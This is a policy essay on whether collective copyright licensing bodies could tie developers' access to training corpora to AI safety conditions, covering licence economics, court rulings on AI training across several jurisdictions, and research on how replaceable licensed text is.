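# Could collective licensing bodies make access to training data conditional on safety practices?

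## How collective licensing works and what a safety condition would add

In collective licensing, one organisation, called a collective licensing body, licenses the works of many copyright owners together and shares the fees among them. These owners, called rightsholders, may be authors, publishers or anyone else who holds the copyright. Collective licensing suits uses that are too small and numerous to negotiate one at a time, such as a school photocopying a chapter. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells schools, universities and businesses a blanket licence, which lets them copy extracts from anything the agency covers for a single fee. The CLA says it covers over 8 million publications and that its licensing revenue over four decades is more than £1.5 billion.

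Several collective licensing bodies now offer licences for AI, some of them to developers, the companies and institutions that train AI models. A body's corpus is the set of works it can license for training. A safety condition would be a licence term about how a developer tests, secures, releases or reports on its models, rather than about copying or payment. A developer that rejected the condition would be refused the corpus, lose access to it later or pay more for it. How strong that threat could be depends on how a body acquires the rights it licenses, which come initially from individual authors and publishers.

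### From an author's mandate to a developer's payment

A British novelist, for example, joins the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) and gives it a mandate, which is authority to license certain uses of a book on the writer's behalf. ALCS's *Book Guidelines* (2026) require the writer to own the copyright or have the publisher's agreement to receive the fees. The publisher works through a parallel body, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS). Both bodies are members of the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which sells the licences.

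Licensing for AI adds a further step, because publishers must supply their content as well as opt in. Tobitt (2026) reported in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* that the UK scheme opened in March 2026 with both requirements. CLA has built the store that will hold the content. Developers are to pay for access, either to train models or for retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while it composes an answer. At the launch CLA was still in early discussions with AI companies, so this example uses an invented buyer for the novel, a developer with $5 billion of yearly model revenue that pays 1% of it, or $50 million a year, for a blanket licence.

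CLA sends the money back along the same route, through ALCS to the writer and through PLS to the publisher. ALCS's *Distribution Rules* (2024) allow a commission of up to 11%, and ALCS holds back a British member's money until the balance reaches £10. Deciding how much the novel has earned is harder. For photocopying and scanning, CLA surveys its customers, and ALCS divides the fees according to the number of copies and pages they record. Training has no obvious equivalent to these records, since a developer would presumably copy the whole store. When income arrives without any data on titles, ALCS's rules give every eligible member an equal share.

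As a rough estimate, if all 8 million publications were in the corpus and shared the hypothetical $50 million equally, each would earn $6.25 a year. After an even split with the publisher and an 11% deduction, the novelist would receive about $2.78 a year and need several years to reach the £10 threshold. A corpus that publishers must opt into would be smaller and the share per title larger, though a developer would probably pay less for it. Other bodies may also keep more of the fee. *AI Licensing 101*, a guide from the American publishers' trade group News/Media Alliance, gives a range of 5% to 30% for collective bodies' management fees and mentions AI start-ups that advertise 25% to 50%. Either way, a typical author has little money at stake, while a publisher with tens of thousands of titles has a lot.

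### Who can say no

The novelist in this example could have refused because the UK scheme is voluntary. Under a voluntary scheme, rightsholders can refuse by not joining, and the licensing body can refuse a developer unless another law requires it to grant a licence. An extended collective licence also covers works by rightsholders who never joined, unless they opt out. Under a statutory licence, the law grants permission in return for payment, so neither the rightsholder nor the licensing body can refuse a developer who pays.

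A safety condition therefore fits a voluntary scheme best. An extended licence could also carry one and would cover more works. Under a statutory licence, the body can claim payment but cannot withhold permission, so it could not impose a safety condition unless the legislature wrote one into the licence. The policy organisation Open Future argues in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) that even a well-functioning licensing market cannot reach most of the content on which developers train, and proposes a collective payment for the EU tied to the training of models. If a payment replaced permission, it would help authors but weaken any scheme that depends on refusing permission.

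### The bodies now offering AI licences

None of the following licensing bodies advertises a licence that makes access depend on a developer's safety practices. The restrictions they publicise concern copying, such as CLA's rule against using AI tools that train on the prompts. CLA describes its Generative AI Solution as a voluntary licence for training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and retrieval. In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) offers an *AI Systems Training License* (2026) that covers training and the later use of the trained system as a service. The Internet Licensing Collective, backed by more than 3,000 media brands and other content owners, opened in November 2026 with Yahoo's answer engine Scout as its first customer, in a deal that concerns content in AI answers (Schwartz, 2026, *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For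 AI Usage*). Australia's Copyright Agency reports in *Collective licensing for AI* (2026) that it already licenses news content for prompts in workplace AI tools and is consulting members on model development. The Swedish music body STIM announced an AI licence in September 2025 (Wolters Kluwer, *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*). *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) examines the AI licences of Nordic bodies and questions whether they fit EU law.

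### Three ways to attach a safety condition

A licensing body that wanted to add a safety condition would first need its members' authority to do so. ALCS's *Code of conduct 2025* (2025) commits the society to act within its members' mandates and to consult them before changing those mandates. An author who authorised ALCS to collect copying fees has not obviously authorised it to negotiate over how a company tests its models.

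Suppose the members agree to require that a developer test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release and show the results to an outside assessor. If this costs the hypothetical developer $15 million a year, the expense equals 0.3% of its revenue but 30% of its licence fee.

The body could make the condition an entry test, signing the licence only after the developer shows that it has the testing programme in place. The corpus now costs the developer $65 million a year in all, so the developer will accept if the corpus is worth at least that much more to it than the best alternative, which might be public-domain text, separate deals with large publishers, or copying without permission where the law allows it. An entry test takes little work because the body checks only once, and it does so when the developer most wants something from it. But the developer can let the programme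 lapse after signing.

Under a continuing duty, the developer promises to keep testing for as long as the licence runs, and the body suspends the licence if the developer stops. The effect of suspension depends on how the developer uses the material. A model already trained on a corpus keeps working when access ends, so the developer loses only the use of that corpus in its next training run. A retrieval product needs the documents every day, so suspension would disrupt it directly. Some licences, like CCC's, also cover running the trained system as a service. Suspending such a licence could in principle stop the developer from offering that service, if the law requires permission for that use.

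The licensing body also has to detect the breach. If it catches a lapse in one year out of four, a developer that saves $15 million a year by skipping the tests will be deterred only if suspension costs it more than $60 million, after subtracting the licence fee it no longer pays. Doubling the detection rate to one year in two halves that threshold to $30 million.

In the mildest version, every developer can license the corpus, but those that meet the safety condition get a discount. To make testing worthwhile for the invented developer, the discount must be at least $15 million, which cuts the fee from $50 million to $35 million. The rightsholders would then be paying for the safety work, and the novelist's $2.78 would fall by about 83 cents. The body could avoid this by setting the standard fee at 1.3% of revenue and taking 0.3 points off for compliance. Rightsholders would then receive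 $50 million from a developer that tests and $65 million from one that does not. But developers could pay the extra $15 million to avoid the tests, and the body would have a financial reason to prefer those that did.

Percentage discounts also work badly when costs do not vary with a developer's size. At 1%, a developer with $1 billion of revenue would owe a fee of only $10 million, so even a free licence would not cover the same $15 million testing bill. A developer with $50 billion of revenue would save $150 million for the same work. A body that wanted to use discounts would probably do better to credit part of what each developer has spent against its fee.

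All of this assumes a 1% fee, which may be far too low. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Mather Economics that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. For the invented developer, that would be $750 million to $1.75 billion a year, and the $15 million for safety would be 2% of the fee or less. The estimate comes from an economic model of what training data is worth, and no developer is known to have agreed to such a rate. Yahoo's fee rises with revenue, but the collective's co-founder Doug Leeds would not tell Guaglione how much Yahoo pays. If the fee were in Mather's range, the safety condition would cost little by comparison, but developers would have a much stronger reason to do without the licence.

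### Bargaining over information as a safety measure

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) make the fullest argument for using this sort of leverage to make AI safer. Their proposal covers more than copyright. They want journalists, researchers, artists, online communities and even the users of AI products to pool the information they produce and hand it to trusted intermediaries, which would negotiate with developers on their behalf. The terms to negotiate would include limits on downstream applications, reporting requirements and future payment for contributors. The first two come close to safety conditions. They also ask regulators to clear such joint bargaining under antitrust law, and they urge producers to block other ways for developers to get the same material without negotiating.

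Vincent and colleagues start from an old problem in economics. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. The people who produce it earn little, while those with the capital to gather and process it earn a lot. They think AI will widen this gap by making it much easier to extract value from public information. At the extreme, they foresee a "capital singularity", in which money, information and market power collect in the hands of one or a few actors.

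They call bargaining a safety measure mainly because they think such an actor would have to set safety aside to get to the top. A market that keeps concentrating would therefore keep selecting for careless winners. Intermediaries with real bargaining power would slow the concentration, and could release information to developers gradually in return for some accountability. Bargaining would also help with testing, they argue, because auditors need material that a model has never seen, and if a few firms hold all the valuable information, outsiders will have none left to test with. A collective licensing body could address this by keeping part of its corpus out of every training licence and lending it to evaluators.

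Vincent and colleagues argue against relying on regulation alone because AI companies have too much political influence, regulation responds slowly and leaves gaps, and states struggle to coordinate. These are fair points, but a licensing body would face some of the same problems, since developers can train in one country and sell in another.

The argument is weakest in the step from bargaining power to safer conduct. They argue for this step in a position paper but don't test it. They offer no experiment, no worked case of a bargain that changed how a developer behaved, and no formal model of one. They assume that trusted representatives would care about more than money, and perhaps that is right. If a typical author stands to earn a few dollars a year, members could plausibly vote to accept a lower fee in exchange for stricter terms. But the fee structures now appearing discourage this.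 Leeds told Guaglione that a fee tied to revenue lets newcomers in cheaply and pays publishers more as a licensee grows. It also gives publishers a stake in that growth. If a safety condition delayed a release and cost the invented developer a tenth of its yearly revenue, its rightsholders would lose $5 million.

Even if a licensing body used its leverage to promote safety, it might get only paperwork. A developer could file the required reports without changing what it builds or releases. Vincent and colleagues offer only a general expectation on this point, that working more closely with data suppliers makes harms easier to foresee.

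A safety condition is also in some tension with their main goal of spreading power more widely. The same $15 million that is 0.3% of the invented developer's revenue would be 15% for a developer with revenue of $100 million, so a uniform condition would favour the largest firms. In another context, Vincent and colleagues suggest a shared pool of data under open licences that exclude only the market leaders. A body could adapt this idea by applying its safety condition only to developers above a certain revenue, but the condition would then not cover small developers of dangerous models.

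## Establish what the body has the legal power to withhold

A collective licensing body can attach conditions only to something that a developer cannot lawfully get without the body's permission. Copyright gives rightsholders control over copying, and a developer copies works when it downloads and processes them for training. But most countries allow some copying without permission. Where the law treats AI training as a permitted use, a developer can train on a lawfully obtained book without meeting the body's safety condition.

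Even in a country where training needs no permission, the body could still refuse to send a developer its own files, such as the clean text in a store like the one CLA has built. How much a refusal would matter depends on what else the developer can get. A developer can buy a published novel and scan it, but it would struggle to replace a newspaper's unpublished archive or this morning's paywalled articles. For most books, then, the body's power comes from copyright, and courts and legislatures are still deciding how far copyright covers training.

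### Fair use in the American courts

The United States has no statute on AI training. Developers there rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. A court decides whether it applies by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Purpose and market effect matter most in the AI cases. When assessing purpose, courts ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it does something new with the work instead of serving the same ends as the original. When assessing market effect, they ask whether the copying deprives the rightsholder of sales, or of licence fees that it could reasonably have expected.

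The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training found for the rightsholder. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. The start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to build a rival search engine. Thomson Reuters refused to license its content because Ross was a competitor, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, which heard the case first. Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from a contractor. Each memo posed a legal question and offered four to six passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The contractor's writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the district court found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 headnotes.

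The Third Circuit affirmed that ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. She also stated that Ross's system "was not a generative AI". It returned passages from existing opinions and generated no new text.

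*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reviews the court's reasoning on each fair use factor. Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote because the headnotes served only to train the system. The court considered the purpose of the training and found the use "minimally transformative, at best", since both companies used headnotes to help people find law. Ross lost on market harm because it was building a substitute for Westlaw.

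The court also discussed licences for training, which matters more to a collective body. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court found a fast-growing market for headnotes as AI training material. Thomson Reuters had sold no such licences to outsiders, but it had trained its own AI search function on the headnotes, and the court rejected the argument that a lack of outside licences disproved the market. Mills's title overstates this finding as a general rule. The court had already found that Ross copied for much the same purpose as Westlaw, in order to replace it. A developer that trains a general chatbot on novels has a better claim to a new purpose, and the Third Circuit did not rule on that claim.

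The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Delaware matters because many American technology companies are incorporated there, so rightsholders can generally sue them there. Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

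Two trial judges in California have ruled on generative models, both in June 2025 and both mostly for the developer. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and Mills reports that the settlement won final approval in July 2026 and required the company to destroy the pirated files. Because Alsup had ruled the training lawful, Anthropic was exposed to damages only for how it had acquired the books, though the sum is often cited as the price of training without a licence. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer that bought one copy of every book in a licensing body's corpus would not need the body's permission to train on them.

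In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but for reasons that give rightsholders more hope. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria thought the use highly transformative but wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He worried about market dilution, in which a model trained on books produces so many competing books that the originals sell less. The plaintiffs lost because they had offered no real evidence of this. A collective body would be well placed to gather it, since it could compare sales across thousands of members' titles before and after AI-written competitors appeared.

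The federal government has sided with the developers. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI in September 2026, although the White House has also proposed letting rightsholders bargain collectively with AI companies. Courts need not follow the department's view. Ross pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement but still lost. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports Thomson Reuters's reply that the statement did not support a fair use defence.

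### Can a licensing body create its own power to refuse?

If courts count lost licence fees as market harm, a collective licensing body would strengthen its own legal position by opening a licensing market. Copying without a licence would then deprive its members of fees, making a finding of fair use less likely. Developers would have more need of the permission that the body can refuse.

After the district court ruled against Ross, the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), the American body that already sells an AI training licence, noted that Ross had the burden of showing that no licensing market existed. CCC predicted that this would become harder to show as publishers signed deals and collective licences came to include AI rights. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a pre-publication report of May 2025, which concluded that the market factor will weigh against fair use where licences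 are available or feasible.

The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) mattered in an earlier case, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which publishers sued an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their files. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, counted the lost licence fees against Texaco, largely because CCC by then offered companies a practical way to pay. Without CCC, the publishers would have had a much weaker case.

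The obvious objection is that this reasoning is circular. A rightsholder loses a fee only if the developer owed one, which is what the court has to decide. If every use that someone might pay for counted as a lost sale, the market factor would always favour the rightsholder. Chhabria rejected the authors' claim for lost licence fees in *Kadrey* for this reason. Alsup reached the same result in *Bartz*, holding that copyright did not entitle authors to a market in training licences.

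Courts have mostly avoided this circularity by deciding first whether the use is transformative. The *Texaco* court counted only harm to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", and it found that Texaco's photocopying was not transformative. The same court considered a history of the Grateful Dead in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). The publisher had reproduced concert posters at thumbnail size after trying and failing to buy a licence. The court held that this use was transformative and refused to count the lost fee, because otherwise a rightsholder could take over a transformative market just by offering licences.

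Under this approach, founding a licensing body helps its members only when a court already doubts that training is transformative. The court in *Ross* did doubt it, so it could count harm to the market for training data without assuming its conclusion. The two California judges thought training a generative model was highly transformative, so a new body would probably change little in their courts. The body would do better there to gather evidence of lost sales, which does not depend on whether anyone owed a licensing fee.

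Supporters of the two parties in *Ross* disagreed on the same question. Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025) supported Thomson Reuters in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*, arguing that counting harm to a training market is not circular and that a rightsholder's refusal to license does not change the analysis. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025) supported Ross, arguing that courts should count harm only to markets for protected expression. On this view, the rightsholder has no market to lose if a developer wants only the facts and patterns in a work. That argument seems more convincing for a search engine that learns which passages answer a question than for a model that can write in a novelist's style, though copyright does not protect style either.

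Safety conditions make it harder for the body to show that it provides a licensing market. In *Texaco*, CCC counted as a market because a company that wanted to pay could easily do so. That would be less true of a body that turned developers away over their testing programmes. In *Cambridge University Press v. Patton* (2014), a case about book excerpts that a university gave its students online, the Eleventh Circuit treated a publisher's failure to offer a licence as a sign that it had little market to lose. A developer could use the same argument against a body whose terms almost nobody accepted. In *Ross*, Thomson Reuters won even though it had refused a licence outright, but it had refused in order to protect its own product, and a body whose business is licensing has no such product. A body that wants a court to recognise its market should therefore be able to show that several developers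 have accepted its safety condition and paid.

Legal uncertainty can give the body bargaining power, as the invented developer from the previous section shows. Over five years, a licence with the safety condition would cost the developer $325 million: $250 million in fees and $75 million for testing. Suppose losing a copyright case would cost it $1.5 billion, the size of the *Bartz* settlement. Leaving aside legal costs and the convenience of the body's files, the full licence is worth buying if the developer thinks its chance of losing is more than about 22%. Without the safety condition, the threshold falls to about 17%. A developer that thought its chance of losing was 20% would therefore accept a licence that required only fees and refuse one that also required testing. If the body's existence raised that estimate to 25%, the developer would accept either licence. A developer that had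 bought its books lawfully would probably expect to lose much less than $1.5 billion, which would raise both thresholds.

### The opt-out in the European Union

In the EU, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. The directive defines mining as automated analysis of text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. Once rightsholders have reserved their rights, a commercial developer needs a licence, which a collective licensing body can refuse. Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research by universities and similar institutions, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it.

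A body that wants the power to refuse must therefore make sure its members opt out properly. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded a photographer's picture in 2021 while building a dataset of images for AI training. The picture agency's website prohibited automated downloading, but only in ordinary prose, which the court held was not machine-readable at the time. A body could write its members' opt-outs in a standard format and check that they work, if the members authorized it to.

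All this assumes that training counts as mining, which the EU's highest court has not yet decided. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, brought by a Hungarian press publisher whose articles appeared in summaries by the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 the Court received the opinion of its Advocate General, an independent adviser whose views it often follows but does not have to. Szpunar (2026) advised the Court that the questions about training were hypothetical and inadmissible, because nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on this publisher's articles. He addressed them anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional.

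Szpunar argues that training a language model involves copying the works, so copyright applies. But he considers the mining exception consistent with the three-step test, a rule of international copyright law. The test allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder. If the Court agrees, a developer in the EU may train on lawfully accessible works unless the rightsholder has opted out. That would be workable for a licensing body, which could still refuse permission for every work whose owner had opted out, though not for the rest.

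The circularity problem also arises in the EU. A body could argue that collective licences have made selling training rights part of a work's normal exploitation, so free mining now conflicts with that exploitation. Szpunar found no such conflict. The opt-out also weakens the argument, because rightsholders who want to sell training licences can reserve their rights and do so.

Press publishers may have a stronger legal claim over retrieval than over training. They have a separate right over online uses of their publications, and Szpunar concluded that retrieval by a chatbot is an online use but training is not. Whether an answer infringes that right would still depend on how the system copies the article and what it shows the user. Suspending access to articles for retrieval also hurts a developer sooner than suspending access for training, so a body that licenses news might do better to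 attach its safety condition to retrieval licenses.

Szpunar also considered whether EU copyright can protect works against training outside the EU. Copyright is normally territorial, so a French author's French copyright does not govern copying in Texas. The EU's AI Act is meant to narrow this gap by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and its preamble says this requirement should apply wherever they train. However, providers owe that duty to regulators, and a preamble does not create a copyright that a licensing body could enforce.

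The Court has not yet ruled. Its judgments usually come three to six months after the Advocate General's opinion, which suggests the first half of 2027. If the Court agrees that the training questions are inadmissible, it may leave them for another case. Szpunar also writes in his introduction that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of what AI will bring about. A judge who shared that outlook might well be sceptical of safety conditions, though Szpunar was not writing about them.

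GEMA, a collective licensing body for music in Germany, has already won a case against OpenAI. It sued because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. It also held that the mining exception covers copying a work to analyse it but not storing it in the finished model. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal. GEMA's suit against the music generator Suno, filed in the same court in January 2025, raised similar issues about songs that closely resembled existing hits.

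If higher courts accept the Munich reasoning, a developer whose model contains copies will need permission to keep running it. A body that suspended a licence could then threaten a product already on sale, as well as keep a corpus out of the next training run. But it would be difficult to prove that the model contains copies. GEMA could show that simple prompts produced the lyrics, whereas most books leave no such obvious trace, so a body would have to find memorised passages title by title.

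### Britain, Japan and India

CLA can refuse permission with some confidence to a developer that trains in Britain, but a refusal would have very little effect on one that trains elsewhere, and few of the largest models are trained in Britain. The British copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs permission. The government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out in December 2024, and authors and musicians objected strongly. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. It argued instead that importing the finished model was an infringement. The High Court rejected that argument in November 2025 because the model did not store Getty's pictures, and Getty obtained permission to appeal.

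Japan gives developers the most freedom of the countries considered here. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed people to use works for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying what the works express. It covers commercial training and has no opt-out. The exception does not cover uses that would unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder, and 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner already sells for data analysis. This is a milder form of the circularity argument. A body that assembled such a database and sold access to it could refuse to let a developer copy it, but the developer could usually still train on the same works found elsewhere.

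India may remove the power to refuse. In December 2025 a committee set up by the commerce ministry proposed giving developers an automatic right to train on any work they can lawfully access, with no opt-out for rightsholders. Developers would pay royalties, at rates set by a government-appointed committee, to a central collecting body that would distribute them to rightsholders. The Indian technology association Nasscom dissented because it wanted a text and data mining exception without compulsory payment. Existing law is also unsettled, since the news agency ANI has sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court over training on its articles.

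### Payment without permission

India's proposal is a statutory licence, and a levy works in much the same way. Many European countries add a small charge to the price of copiers and storage devices and pass the money to rightsholders as compensation for private copying. Someone who buys a hard drive does not ask an author's permission, and the author cannot refuse it.

A compulsory fee may suit rightsholders who mainly want to be paid. It can cover works that no voluntary body would sign up, which is Open Future's case for a collective payment in the EU. Authors also do not need to prove which book went into which model. But the body could not enforce a safety condition, because it could not withhold permission from a developer that paid. If the law set the fee at 1% of revenue, the invented developer would pay its $50 million, cancel the $15 million testing programme and keep its permission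 to train. The body could sue only if the developer failed to pay.

A legislature could make safety testing a condition of the statutory licence, but it would then be regulating AI safety itself and could more simply require the tests of every developer, whether or not they train on copyrighted works. A licensing body that still wanted its own influence would have to rely on controlling access to the files it holds. The Indian proposal applies only to works a developer can lawfully access and would not make publishers open their archives, so a publisher could still ask for safety commitments in return for material the developer could not otherwise get.

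People who want authors paid and people who want safety conditions may disagree about legislation, even though both object to unlicensed training. Someone designing a safety scheme should oppose a compulsory licence that replaces permission, or at least ask for an opt-out. An author who expects a few dollars a year from a voluntary scheme might reasonably prefer the compulsory payment.

The table gives the position in December 2026 for a commercial developer that has lawful access to a work and trains in the jurisdiction.

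| Jurisdiction | Can the body refuse permission to train? | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Only if the training is not fair use. Refusal is most likely to hold where the product competes with the works. | Uncertain for generative models. Two trial judges ruled for developers, and the Third Circuit's ruling for Thomson Reuters concerned a system that was not generative. |
| European Union | Yes for works whose owners have validly opted out, except against research institutions. Probably not for other works. | Moderately certain. The Advocate General supports this reading, but the Court of Justice has not ruled. |
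| United Kingdom | Yes, because the mining exception covers only non-commercial research. | Fairly certain, but of limited use while developers train abroad. |
| Japan | Usually not. The body may be able to stop a developer copying a database that it sells for analysis. | Fairly certain on the general rule, less so on the limits of the exception. |
| India | Perhaps under existing law. Not under the proposed mandatory licence. | Uncertain while the court case and the proposal are unresolved. |

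## Gather enough works, and deal with those who stay out

Even a licensing body with a clear legal right to refuse access has little bargaining power if a developer can get similar text elsewhere. It also has to deal with rightsholders who don't join and developers who decline its licence.

### What makes a corpus hard to replace

The size of its collection alone gives a licensing body little leverage. For *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) collected every usable Swedish article that the publisher Bonnier News had put out since 1991. After removing duplicates, they had 14.6 million articles, or 8.5 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. For *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) assembled 4.5 trillion tokens of web text from sites that allow AI crawlers, more than 500 times as much.

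Recency, quality and exclusivity probably matter more. Nobody has had time to copy or summarise an article published this morning, and edited text has fewer errors than the average web page. Exclusivity matters because a developer can do without a publisher whose facts also appear on many other sites.

Fan and colleagues tested what happens when publishers withdraw. They trained small language models, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 100 billion tokens of web text each. The text for one model came from the full collection, and the text for another came only from sites that did not block AI crawlers as of January 2025, which excluded 8% of the collection. Averaged over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first model scored 42.5 and the second 42.8, so removing the blocked sites made no visible difference. A third model, trained without the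 blocked sites or 1,158 news publishers, scored 42.6.

They think republication explains much of this. Before they removed the blocked sites, 0.354% of the documents shared a long passage with the *New York Times*. Afterwards 0.267% did, so about three quarters of the overlap remained despite the newspaper's withdrawal.

Medical text was harder to replace. When the researchers added the blocked medical sites to the last stage of a more fully trained model's training, its score on questions drawn from biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0. Adding the blocked news sites instead did not help, even on questions based on Reuters articles. These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and Fan and colleagues do not establish whether larger models would lose more.

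A Norwegian experiment found a larger effect. The culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, so de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained seventeen 7-billion-parameter models with and without publishers' books and newspapers. The model trained on both scored 6.73% higher on average than the model trained on neither. Further training on newspapers raised the weaker model's scores by 6.37%, though some of that gain may come from the extra training itself. Further training on fiction lowered its scores by 1.40%. The tests included little creative writing, so they may undervalue novels, but a body representing novelists could not use these results to ask for much.

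The gap almost disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. Large developers already have such models, so this case is more realistic for them. After seeing the results, some rightsholders disputed whether their agreements let the team release models trained on their newspapers. The team removed about a billion words and retrained, and the new models performed about as well as the old ones.

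Borggren and colleagues also started from an existing model, but they tested it on local knowledge. Training it on a mixture that was 70% Bonnier articles raised its score on facts about Sweden from 20.6 to 42.2, on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. Its average on a general Swedish benchmark fell slightly, from 58.7 to 57.4. A smaller model got worse at editorial tasks when trained only on Bonnier's articles. Adding some code, English or other Swedish text usually turned that loss into a small gain, and the mixture with all three scored highest.

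Books show a similar split between specific and general knowledge. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) asked language models to fill in names missing from passages of 12,916 books, some of them in a pirated collection called Books3. The models did better on books in the collection, especially the less popular ones, which people quote less often elsewhere. Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that the reported gain of 21% to 23% depends on a very narrow definition of performance. That criticism is fair if the question is how good the models are in general. *Stacked from One* (2026) provides some evidence of a broader benefit, reporting that models trained without Books3 were worse at predicting text.

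A body would therefore do better to represent nearly all of a narrow field, such as Swedish regional news or medical journals, than a small share of every field. It should also look for developers whose customers need that field. Bonnier's archive would matter to a company that sells research tools to Swedish newsrooms, but probably not to one that sells coding assistants.

Developers can also get more training data from the text they already have by using a model to rewrite it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a system that rephrases and reformats documents. In tests on small models, leaving out the reformatting lowered scores for world knowledge by 4.6%, and leaving out the rephrasing lowered a score for language understanding by 4.0%. A developer with a modest lawful collection may therefore need less text from others. But rewriting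 cannot supply facts that neither the original text nor the rewriting model contains, so it threatens a body that licenses general prose more than one that licenses current news.

### Publishers that do better alone

The publishers whose works are hardest to replace need a collective body least. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) puts the number of licensing deals between rightsholders and AI companies at about 280 by April 2026. The largest are worth far more than a share of a collective fee. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth over $250 million across five years and that Google pays Reddit $60 million a year. News Corp gets at least $50 million a year on average from one developer, as much as the invented developer would pay for the entire corpus.

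Book publishers can also earn more by licensing on their own. HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author. The equal split in the earlier example gave each title $6.25 a year.

Small rightsholders rarely get such offers. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 public deals and found only six that shared revenue with the people who made the content. Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid its volunteer writers nothing. A collective body appeals to people like these, but their works may be the easiest to replace.

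Most direct deals are non-exclusive, so a large publisher could join the body and keep licensing its works separately. The body's corpus would look bigger, but a developer that already had a licence from the publisher would not want to pay for the same works twice. The body would also lose its power to withhold those works from developers.

A single publisher that sells similar material without a safety condition can undercut the body. Suppose it offers the invented developer an archive as useful as the body's corpus. The body charges $50 million and meeting its condition costs another $15 million, so the publisher can charge anything under $65 million and still be cheaper. The safety condition therefore gives publishers a reason to stay out, because an outsider can charge up to $15 million more than the body does.

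This works best when the developer is deciding what to train on next. A developer that can truthfully say it will leave the members' books out of its next model is in a much stronger position than one that has already copied them. A licence from someone else doesn't settle the members' claims over that copying, so the body still has something to sell.

### Keeping publishers in

The strongest remedy is an exclusive mandate, which makes the body the only seller of a member's training rights, so a developer could not get the works from the member without accepting the condition. But a publisher earning $50 million a year from a direct deal would have good reason not to sign. Large music publishers in the United States have tried to withdraw only their digital rights from collective bodies to sell them directly. Competition law may also limit exclusivity. An exclusive mandate suits small rightsholders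 better, such as the novelist who would earn $2.78 a year, because they have no direct deal to give up.

A clause on most-favoured terms would restrict the publisher less. The publisher could keep selling directly and negotiating its own price, but only under safety conditions at least as strict as the body's, so developers could not avoid the conditions by buying from it. Compliance would be hard to check because direct deals are mostly confidential. Jia and colleagues found no public price for 57 of the 73 deals they studied, and the other terms are often just as hard to find. The body would need the right to send an auditor to read members' contracts.

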